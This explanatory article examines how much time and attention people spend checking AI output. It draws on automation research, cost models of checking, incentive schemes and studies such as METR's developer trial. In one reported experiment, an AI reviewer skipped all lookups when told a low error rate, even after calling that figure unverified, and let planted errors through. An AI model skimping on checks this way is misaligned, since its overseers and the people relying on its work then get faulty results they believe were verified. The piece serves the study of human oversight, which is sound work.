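# How AI assistance changes the time and attention people spend supervising model output

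## What supervising model output involves and how its time is counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, can draft a report, a contract or a piece of software in seconds or minutes. A person then has to decide whether to use the draft. This work is called review, verification, oversight or being the "human in the loop". The time it takes has to be subtracted from the time the model saves on drafting. Review is also a chance to catch the model's mistakes. A worker who reviews drafts faster spends less time on them, but may or may not catch as many mistakes.

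### The parts of the job that remain

Suppose a policy analyst needs a four-page brief on a change in import rules and asks a model to draft it. She first specifies who will read the brief, which documents the model should use and what to leave out, then waits for the draft. She reads it, compares two figures with the source documents and looks up a citation. All of this is checking, which means examining an output to find out whether it is correct and fit for use. One figure is wrong and the third page misses the point, so she corrects the figure by hand and prompts the model for a new third page. Correcting, re-prompting and redoing all count as repair, and the new page also needs checking. She then approves the brief by sending it to her manager under her own name.

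The manager doubts a claim and spends ten minutes confirming that it is correct. A week later, the client's lawyer discovers that the brief cites a repealed regulation. The citation is an escaped error, meaning a fault that is still in the work when someone hands it over or uses it.

Supervisory time is all the time that everyone involved spends specifying, waiting for, checking, repairing and approving a model's output. The analyst's timesheet alone would show a large saving on this brief, because it leaves out the manager's ten minutes and the lawyer's afternoon. *AI Debt*, a preprint on generative AI in legal practice, education and other professional work, likens the leftover checking and rework to a loan whose burden often falls on someone other than the borrower. It therefore recommends measuring the whole workflow, not only the time the user saves.

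Waiting is harder to count than the other items in the list. If the analyst answers e-mail while the model writes, she loses little beyond the effort of returning to the task, so counting every minute of the wait would overstate the burden.

Other writers define supervision differently. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines an "oversight burden" in software engineering as the cumulative effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what an AI tool produces. This definition leaves out specifying and waiting, and Garousi treats the strain of repeated prompting and of choosing between plausible alternatives separately, as cognitive overload. The column draws on eight sources, seven of them blogs and other posts by practitioners, so it is more useful for its vocabulary than as evidence of how large the burden is. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking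 from a firehose’* (2026) describes the human in the loop as someone who checks and approves outputs, decides ambiguous cases, gives feedback, and has the authority to overturn what the model produced. That authority belongs in the description because someone who reads every draft but cannot reject one spends supervisory time without providing oversight.

Programmers have formal versions of some of these steps. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. A reviewer who approves it without writing any comment has given a silent approval. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running tools, such as commands on a computer. A person can approve some of its actions in advance through permission prompts, each of which is a request to allow one action. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts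 without asking about each action. This cuts the time spent on individual permissions to nearly nothing, and the person may or may not make up for it by examining the finished work.

### Time and attention

An analyst can spend ten minutes looking for faults in a draft or following its fluent argument and agreeing with it, and the recorded time would be the same. This problem is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed a classic method of keeping plant operators alert, having them write down instrument readings at intervals, and remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

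A reviewer can also pay close attention in very little time. A specialist who knows where drafts on import rules usually go wrong may turn straight to the tariff table and find the bad figure within a minute. Minutes are therefore a decent measure of how much working time checking takes up, but a poor measure of how carefully anyone looked. Neither time nor attention equals the number of errors caught, since an attentive reader may not know enough to recognise a fault. When a reviewer approves a draft without comment, the record may not show whether they read every line and found nothing to say or read none of it.

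### Counting checking time

One identity helps to keep claims about checking apart:

checking time = number of outputs × coverage × minutes per examined output

Coverage is the share of outputs or actions that a person examines at all. Here is the identity with invented figures for an office before and after it starts using a model heavily.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 20 | 60 |
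| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Minutes per examined draft | 15 | 8 |
| Total checking time | 300 minutes | 336 minutes |
| Drafts nobody reads | 0 | 18 |

The office now spends 8 minutes checking each draft it reads, down from 15, or an average of 5.6 minutes across all 60 drafts, read and unread. Its total checking time has risen by 36 minutes. Its oversight is also less complete, since 18 drafts go out unread. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the model "reduced the checking burden" and both cite correct figures.

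With three times as many drafts, the office can stay within the old 300 minutes only if it averages at most 5 minutes per draft, either by spending 5 minutes on every draft or by spending 15 minutes on a third of them. Reading all 60 drafts as carefully as before would take 900 minutes. So even if a study finds that a tool halves the time per check, we can't determine the total checking time without also counting the outputs.

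Adding errors to the example takes two more invented numbers. Say one draft in ten contains a serious fault, and a reader who examines a faulty draft finds the fault four times in five, at either reading speed (which is generous to the faster one). Say also that the 18 unread drafts are a random selection. Then

escaped errors = number of outputs × share with a fault × (1 − coverage × share of faults found on examination)

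Before, 2 of the 20 drafts are faulty and on average 0.4 faults escape. After, 6 of the 60 are faulty, and on average the readers examine 4.2 of those and catch 3.36, so 2.64 escape. The share of faults that escape rises from 20% to 44%, while checking time rises by 12%. These figures assume that drafts are selected at random. If the readers skip only drafts they have good reason to consider routine, far fewer faults may escape.

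Under these definitions, a redrafted page is a new output, so outputs should be counted by version, not by finished brief. When the manager rereads what the analyst has already read, the manager's minutes are added to the analyst's, but coverage does not rise because the draft already counted as examined. Coverage is a lenient measure because even a ten-second glance counts as examining a draft, and an average of 8 minutes can come from a few careful readings and many glances. The identity covers only checking, so time spent specifying, waiting, repairing and approving has to be added to get supervisory time.

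### Ways of measuring it

The most detailed records come from people who label recordings of their own work. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers do a short coding task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered completions as they typed. Right afterwards, each programmer watched the screen recording and labelled every stretch between two logged events with one of twelve activities. These include writing a prompt, waiting for a suggestion, verifying it, editing it, and "deferring thought" (accepting a suggestion while intending to check it later).

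This method captures mental activity that a keystroke record can't show. It depends on fresh memory and willing volunteers, so it suits tasks that last minutes rather than working weeks. Each stretch gets a single label, even when the programmer did two things in it. The recording doesn't capture problems that appear after the session, such as a security hole in accepted code.

Software logs cover far more people at almost no cost, but they record only when the tool showed a suggestion and when the user accepted or rejected it, so researchers have to guess what the user did in between. Mozannar and colleagues could use the labels to test an obvious guess, that checking lasts from when a suggestion appears until the user accepts it. For suggestions that programmers accepted but put off thinking about, the average time before acceptance was 3.25 seconds. Including the checking after acceptance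 raised the average to 15.21 seconds. Even when programmers had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it 19% of the time. These times should not be applied to current products, because Copilot in 2022 was much more limited than today's agents. The problem with the logs remains, however, because a click on "accept" records a decision to keep text on the screen, and the user may check that text before the click, after it or never.

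Time stamps, such as those recording when a programmer opened a pull request and when a colleague approved it, measure elapsed time, so they help find queues but are a poor measure of effort. For example, a change that waited from Friday evening to Monday morning has a review time of two and a half days, though people may have spent only four minutes reviewing it.

Surveys and diaries can capture work that no software records, such as a manager's phone call to ask where a figure came from, and they can cover a whole week across many occupations. But people misjudge how long their work took.

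In an audit, an independent expert re-examines a sample of approved outputs, or a researcher plants known faults before the review and counts how many survive it. An audit is the only one of these methods that counts escaped errors directly, but it doesn't measure how long the review took. If the faults weren't planted, the count also leaves out any that the auditor misses. A study therefore needs both an audit and a measure of time to show whether checking became faster without getting worse.

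### The question before language models

Engineers and psychologists faced the same question in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. The 1983 paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about industrial process control. She argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation, but leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks come down to monitoring the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, calling for help or taking over.

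She argues that monitoring is harder than it looks. People can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The company installed the control system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is asked to check that the system is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what basis the operator has for judging that.

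Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that feel when an emergency requires them to take over, and may also have lost some of the skill. Bainbridge also described how an aid can add to the workload when the operator still makes the decision and then has to check the computer's answer too. One of her remedies was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

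Only some of this applies to the analyst's brief. Unlike a chemical process, a draft doesn't change while the person supervising it thinks. The points about skill and background knowledge apply better. An analyst who has stopped writing briefs herself will eventually know less about import rules than the person who used to catch the bad figure.

The term "vigilance decrement," which comes from this older research, recurs in work on language models. It refers to the fall in detection when people watch for rare events over a long period. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, date its laboratory study to N. H. Mackworth's work of 1948 and review a long dispute over what exactly declines. Much of the dispute uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes an observer's sensitivity (how well she can tell a real target from a harmless event) from her criterion (how sure she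 must be before she reports one). Detections fall if sensitivity drops, if the criterion becomes stricter, or if the observer stops paying attention. Klein and Feltmate note that it is hard to tell from the scores whether attention has lapsed or the other two changes have combined, and the time spent on watch would be the same in every case.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more broadly as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated aids in aviation and other settings, distinguished two errors that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, people follow the aid's directive without checking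 it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The analyst makes an omission error if the model's list of legal risks leaves one out and she never thinks of it. She makes a commission error if she keeps the model's wrong tariff figure with the correct table open beside her. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* presents an integrated model in which attention is central to both automation bias and complacency.

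Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong output because one trusts the model more than its error rate warrants. This is narrower than letting an error escape. If a tool errs once in a hundred thousand uses, someone who skips the check and misses an error has not overrelied on it.

The analyst with 60 drafts has too much to look at, while Bainbridge's operator had too little. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth calls the first problem a verification burden and the second "vigilance atrophy", and warns that one person can face both on the same day and that they call for almost opposite responses. Sending the analyst fewer drafts would help her, but sending fewer permission prompts to someone supervising a nearly faultless agent could leave them with even less to keep them watching.

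## Models of how much checking is worth doing

The analyst with 60 drafts has to decide how long to spend on each one. Two minutes may be too short to notice a wrong tariff figure, and an hour of checking may cost more than the error would. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a small model of this choice. It is an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher who works on AI software and prepared it with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anyone can check the algebra, which mostly follows the search theory B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy in the 1940s. There is more reason for caution about the paper's experiment.

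### When a draft is worth checking

Suppose an AI hands over a draft that contains a fault with probability q. The model needs four more quantities, all in minutes:

- k, the average time it takes to find the fault if there is one
- R, the time it takes to repair a fault that the checker has found
- c, the cost of an escaped error to whoever has to deal with it
- V, the time the checker spends looking

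If the draft has a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

If k is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The returns diminish because the checker finds the same fraction of the remaining faults each minute, and fewer remain each time.

The first minute has a chance of roughly q/k of turning up a fault, and each find saves c − R minutes, because someone pays for a repair instead of an escaped error. A minute of looking costs a minute. Checking therefore pays only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means only if the error rate is above

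q* = k / (c − R)

When the error rate is higher than q*, the checker should continue until the chance that the draft holds a fault she hasn't found, q × exp(−V/k), has fallen to q*. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k × ln(q/q*)

In Lijo's worked example k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error costs ten hours to unwind. The threshold q* is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas give these results at different error rates:

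| Error rate of the AI | Best checking time | Share of faults found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the office can check about fifteen times as many drafts in the same total time. Checking 100 drafts at the old error rate takes about 20 hours, and so does checking about 1,490 at the new one. But an average of 12.6 errors get through in the larger batch, compared with 0.85 in the smaller one.

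The fifteenfold figure covers checking alone. If the analyst also needs three minutes to specify each draft (an invented number), her time per draft, including repair, falls from about 16 minutes to just under 4. Her total time would then return to its earlier level if she handled a little over four times as many drafts. As the AI's error rate falls, work that doesn't shrink with it, such as specifying drafts, takes up a larger share of her supervisory time.

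### Why a better AI may not mean fewer escaped errors

As the last column of the table shows, when the AI's error rate is above the threshold q*, a better AI saves time but barely changes the share of drafts with an escaped error. This is because the checker always stops when the remaining chance of an undiscovered fault is no longer worth another minute. With a poor AI, she has to look for a long time to reach that point. With a good one, she starts close to it and stops almost at once, so she finds only 15% of the few faults there are. Quality improves only when the error rate drops below q*, where she stops checking altogether.

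Easier checking, by contrast, improves quality. If placing sources beside each figure halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would also halve, to about 0.42%, and so would the rate of escaped errors. Checking a draft at a 10% error rate would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. At a 1% error rate, the checker would spend more time, about 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because more checking would be worthwhile.

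The result assumes that each draft has at most one fault that matters, that repairs introduce no new faults, and that nobody wastes time on false alarms. It also assumes that the checker decides in advance how long to look, knows the AI's error rate, and counts the full harm of a missed error, even if it falls on someone else. Finally, it assumes there is always more to check, whereas a real brief may contain just nine figures, and the checker can verify them all.

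Lijo tried two other detection curves, and under both the escape rate drifted as the AI improved. If the checker stops as soon as she finds a fault, errors escape in 0.60% of drafts when the AI's error rate is 30% and in 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors escape with the better AI. The model holds k fixed, which seems doubtful to me in one respect.

A better AI's remaining errors may be harder to spot. If k doubled to 10 minutes while the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the threshold would rise to 1.7%. The error rate would then be below the threshold, so nobody would have reason to check, and 1% of drafts would contain uncaught errors, slightly more than with the worse AI.

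The error rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

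### What overreliance does to the clock

If the analyst believes the AI errs in 1% of drafts when it errs in 10%, she checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. She also finds fewer faults, so she spends less time on repair. By the clock, she saves about 12 minutes per draft.

Her short check finds 15% of the faults instead of 92%, so she misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, the additional missed errors take up about 46 minutes per draft. Her timesheet records only the 12 minutes she saved, but everyone together loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft.

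Too much distrust does less harm than too much trust. In the same example, a checker who assumes that every draft is faulty, when one in ten is, wastes about 7 minutes per draft.

The exact figures depend on the exponential detection curve, but Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a checker who underestimates the error rate never takes longer or lets fewer errors through than one who knows it. But finishing quickly and making mistakes doesn't prove that someone underestimated the error rate. They may be overrelying on the AI, or may have judged correctly that mistakes would do little harm. Lijo notes that either could explain why management consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong on one task. An experimenter would have to vary the stakes, or tell participants the true error rate, to distinguish between these explanations.

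### The ceiling on any speed-up

Even with a perfect AI, a job can't take less time than people still spend on it. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and specifying it, waiting for the output and checking the output take P, L and V minutes, AI can speed up the task by a factor of at most H/(P + L + V). This is Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole process can speed up.

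OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for how long professional tasks take to do and to check. It collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare unlabeled work by AI and by a human professional. On the 220 published tasks, the professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess the work the first time they graded a task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about four and a half minutes to produce a result, 90 times faster than the professionals.

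Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated what happens when an expert reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time, so the expert redoes 61% of tasks:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The single-attempt procedure is 1.12 times faster than working without the AI. If the expert asks for new attempts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the single-attempt procedure is slower than working alone.

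Lijo notes that this estimate depends on how long it takes to fix a rejected draft. In the worst case, the whole task has to be redone. In the best case, fixing faults takes no time and the job takes 113.5 minutes, which is 3.56 times faster. The speed-up is therefore between 1.12 and 3.56, but the data don't determine where. There is some reason to think it is above 1.12, because when other experts re-rated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of these losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic.

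Stronger AI has appeared since and should bring the result closer to the upper end. Even with an instant and perfect AI, the result could not exceed 404/109, or 3.7, unless review became shorter. The 109 minutes are an imperfect measure of review time because the graders were ranking two or more pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one, but had no client to answer to. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing the professional's own work and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They also assume that review catches everything.

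### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model by having one AI check another's drafts. Each draft was a brief with nine figures on three companies, taken from financial filings made after the AIs' training data was collected. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the lines of the original statements one at a time, so checking a whole draft took nine lookups. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking every line takes less time on average than checking none if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

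In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the prompt gave the true rate, the AI reviewer always looked something up, and no wrong figures got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. In the prompt's units, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in missed errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. Errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs, and in 26 of those 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

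The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line exposing the error, so errors escaped only when it hadn't looked at one. In this test, overreliance therefore let errors through only by reducing effort, as in the model. Other results fit the model less well. It predicts that checking time rises gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the reviews with a truthfully stated error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It also predicts a constant trickle of escaped errors, which didn't appear because nine lookups covered everything there was to check.

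The test also included drafts without planted errors. The drafting AI, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so there was nothing to find in these drafts. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet do the whole job alone.

These results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received the costs in its prompt and often wrote out the arithmetic before deciding. A tired analyst isn't given these costs, and she may keep checking out of pride or stop because the workday is over.

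### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's checker counts every minute lost to an escaped error, including the lawyer's, but many real checkers don't. Suppose the analyst bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes and the client bears the rest. Putting 60 in place of 600 raises her threshold to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a 10% error rate she now has no reason to check, even though her estimate of the AI's error rate is exactly right. Not checking saves her about 13 minutes of checking and repair per draft, but raises the total time per draft, counting everyone's, from 18 minutes to 60.

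*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a fuller model. A worker can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's work unchecked, or check it and redo the task if she finds an error. Her employer has more at stake in the result than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

In their illustrative example, a worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to her and 26 more to her employer, who also loses 0.3 units for each unit of effort she spends. Doing the task herself takes her 2 units of effort, and she is too poor at spotting errors for checking the AI's work to be worth her while. Passing it on unchecked saves her 2 units and loses her an average of 1.4 (ten percentage points of 14), so she does it. Her employer saves 0.6 units but loses an average of 2.6.

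If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the worker would lose 2.1 units by delegating, so she would keep doing the work herself. Improving the AI from 60% to 65% can therefore lower the success rate of her work from 75% to 65%, because she would then delegate. A colleague who is good at spotting errors would gain from the same AI, and so would the employer.

In this model, the worker switches abruptly between delegating nothing and delegating everything because her payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates. The abruptness comes partly from the model's assumptions, and Huang and colleagues found that the transition became smoother when they added an increasing penalty for delegation. In an office with easy and hard tasks, workers would probably switch one kind of task at a time.

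The more serious objection is that nobody has tested the model on data. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI, but they present this as a way to derive the parameters, not as a validation. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on every finding in 39.5% of cases, down from 44.7%. The model would predict a change in this direction for a weak checker, but the difference is only two cases out of 38.

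An employer can also change who makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a person who doesn't decide has less reason to put effort into learning which option is best, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes as people falling asleep at the wheel. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that needs the person's effort is more likely to give the person authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

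The first of these remedies is sensible, because a reviewer who cannot reject a draft provides no oversight. The other two are hard to recommend where the AI's errors reach customers or patients. They make sense only if the extra human effort catches more errors than the worse AI adds and the organisation has no better way to keep people attentive.

### Paying people to stay alert

A firm can instead pay people to check the AI's output, but the rarer the AI's errors, the more it has to pay people to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI, describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

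The bonus needed to motivate checking rises as the AI's error rate falls. Suppose a thorough check finds every error but takes effort that the checker values at $5, and the firm pays her a bonus for each correct output. If the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile for her. At a 1% error rate it has to be at least $500, and at 0.1% at least $5,000. The firm pays the bonus on every correct output, including those the AI got right without her.

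*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only according to accuracy, not just simple bonuses, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Spot checks on a random sample of outputs don't help, since nearly all the sampled outputs are correct too.

Their proofs assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which leaves out penalties. A $500 fine for each error would give the checker the same incentive at a 1% error rate and cost the firm nothing. The threat of losing a job or licence works similarly, but only up to what the checker has to lose, and only for errors that someone traces to her.

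Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The firm corrupts a small share of the AI's outputs, for which it knows the right answers, and pays the checker a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If it plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $100 for each correction, she earns $5 per check on average, which just covers her effort, and the firm pays $5 per output. Both figures stay the same however reliable the AI is. This is the best available answer to the claim that better AI must make oversight unaffordable, and it removes much of the reason to choose a worse AI.

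Planting errors works only if the checker can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes, but a firm with a very reliable AI has few past mistakes to reuse. Some faults are also harder to plant than others. A page that misses the point, for example, is much harder to fake than a wrong tariff figure. Checkers would also spend working time on errors planted only to keep them alert, and that time should count as supervisory time.

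### Verification as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument from one checker to the whole economy. They expect computing power to keep lowering the cost of producing work with AI, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. Verification then limits how much of the AI's output is useful.

In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

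expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

The time it takes to discover a mistake varies from milliseconds for a programming error caught by a compiler to what may be years for a bad investment. Experts can shorten the wait by foreseeing the result, but they also charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, hiring a better expert makes verification more expensive. For instance, if an expert with twice the experience takes half as long but earns four times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much.

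A firm can use the AI safely on a task only if the AI is cheaper than a person and verification costs no more than the firm is willing to pay for it. If the AI is cheap but verification is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use the AI's output without verifying it, unless liability makes them pay for failures. They expect experts to concentrate in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are costly to the firm, and to check samples of the output instead of all of it. The supply of experts may also shrink, because juniors learn by doing the routine work that the AI takes over. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill among plant operators.

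Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

One weakness of the theory is that it makes verification scarce almost by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a software test that a program passes or fails, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. Verification then consists of whatever nobody has managed to automate. They also acknowledge that in some fields, such as mathematical proofs, checking takes far less effort than producing. The model can't be used to determine how much work remains hard to verify, which is an empirical question.

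Their formula also leaves out the AI's error rate. In the worked example of Lijo's model, a tenfold improvement in that rate cuts checking by up to 11.5 minutes per draft, so a shortage of checkers appears only if output grows faster than checking time per draft shrinks. Their formula also counts how many years someone remains responsible for an investment, which is of little use to a manager deciding how many hours of reading to schedule.

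Firms may also be able to check less without letting more errors through if they can tell which outputs are risky. In *The Checking Problem*, another preprint by one independent researcher, Ahuja (2026) ran four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item, a reviewer who started with the items it was least confident in would have had to check 49% of all items. The remaining error rate stayed within the 1% target in 17 of 20 configurations. Without stated confidence, the reviewer would have had to check every item, largely because Ahuja assumes that a reviewer with no confidence scores has no basis for skipping any.

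The study had no human participants, so it measures how much a reviewer would need to check, not how well people do the checking. The saving also depends on the task. When the AI summarised long filings, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct items from incorrect ones, so a reviewer who relied on it to decide what to check would have skipped items almost at random.

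## Timed experiments on single tasks

Researchers can measure how AI affects working time by timing people on the same kind of task with and without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) did this for writing tasks. People with AI took 40% less time and received 18% higher grades, according to Lijo's table of published results.

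Checking can take longer even when the total time falls. In an invented example, a writer used to spend 25 minutes drafting an announcement and 5 minutes rereading it. With AI assistance, she spends 3 minutes on a prompt and 15 minutes checking the output. Her total time has fallen by 40%, from 30 minutes to 18, but her checking time has tripled. A colleague could also take 18 minutes by spending 16 rewording prompts and 2 glancing at the result. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record the time spent on each activity as well as the total.

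### What programmers did with their minutes

Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label recordings of their own sessions with the 2022 version of Copilot. Each programmer did one of eight short tasks, such as writing a simple statistical model or adding a function to existing code. The tasks took 12 minutes on average.

Five of the twelve labels cover work that comes from using Copilot, such as prompting and verifying. The other seven cover things programmers do anyway: thinking about what to write, writing new code, editing their own code, writing documentation, looking things up, testing and debugging, and not thinking about the code at all.

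Verifying suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session, followed by writing new code at 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all five Copilot activities took 51.5%. The programmers differed a lot, but all except one spent at least a tenth of the session verifying.

When programmers accepted a Copilot suggestion and put off checking it, they later edited it 53% of the time, compared with 18% for suggestions they had verified first. Some of this difference may come from the suggestions themselves, since a programmer may accept an incomplete line just to see what Copilot suggests next.

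The study had no group without Copilot, so it can't establish whether the programmers saved time overall. Seventeen of the 21 agreed that they had finished faster, though none had done the task both with and without Copilot. The labels also don't show how good the checking was. Six participants said they were concerned about the quality of their code, and one worried that bugs could slip in unnoticed.

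### METR's trial with experienced developers

Many early controlled experiments used tasks that researchers had made up. In one by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with Copilot wrote a basic web server in 56% less time. They could see the automated tests that the server had to pass, so they could do much of the checking by running them.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on real work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

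Each developer listed issues to work on in their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

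The developers recorded only the time they actively worked on an issue. They reported the time before submitting a pull request separately from the time spent on any fixes after a colleague's review. Because they had defined each issue before the coin toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller ones.

The participants completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each on average. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

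The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

AI is 1 for issues on which the developer could use AI and 0 for the others. The forecast corrects for some issues being harder. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time. The issues randomly assigned to "AI allowed" happened to be somewhat harder, so the uncorrected increase in average time was larger, at 34%.

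### How much of the slowdown was checking

METR also had people watch 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings and label what each developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After unusable recordings were removed, 74 issues remained, 44 of them with AI allowed. On those 44, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some time writing prompts. Compared with the issues without AI, they spent smaller shares of their time writing code and looking for information, and a somewhat larger share idle, with nothing happening on the screen.

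These shares suggest that review was only part of the slowdown. If an issue would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would account for about 11 of the 119 minutes (9%) and waiting for about 5 (4%). Without either, the issue would still take about 104 minutes. This calculation is rough because the shares come from 44 issues and the 19% slowdown comes from all 246.

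The 9% probably understates the time spent checking, because testing and debugging had a separate label, and developers also check the AI's code by running tests. But the 9% also includes time spent cleaning up code, which is repair.

The difference between Mozannar's 22.4% and METR's 9% doesn't show that checking had become quicker by 2025. Mozannar's programmers could label what they were thinking, while METR's labellers could only see the screen. The 2022 tasks were also much shorter, and Copilot's suggestions kept interrupting people as they typed.

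Three quarters of the developers in METR's study said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's proposals, so they spent some of their checking time on code they threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself.

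Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they call this part of the analysis speculative. The AI was unreliable, the projects were large, and the developers relied on undocumented knowledge that the AI lacked. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add. AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task, and one developer who was new to a tool called Git hooks thought that AI had saved him three hours. The fifth possible cause was that developers overestimated how much AI helped, which may have led them to use it too often.

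Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between pull requests written with and without AI. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on fixes when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. These projects have strict standards, so developers had to spend time improving poor AI drafts or writing the code by hand.

### How fast it felt

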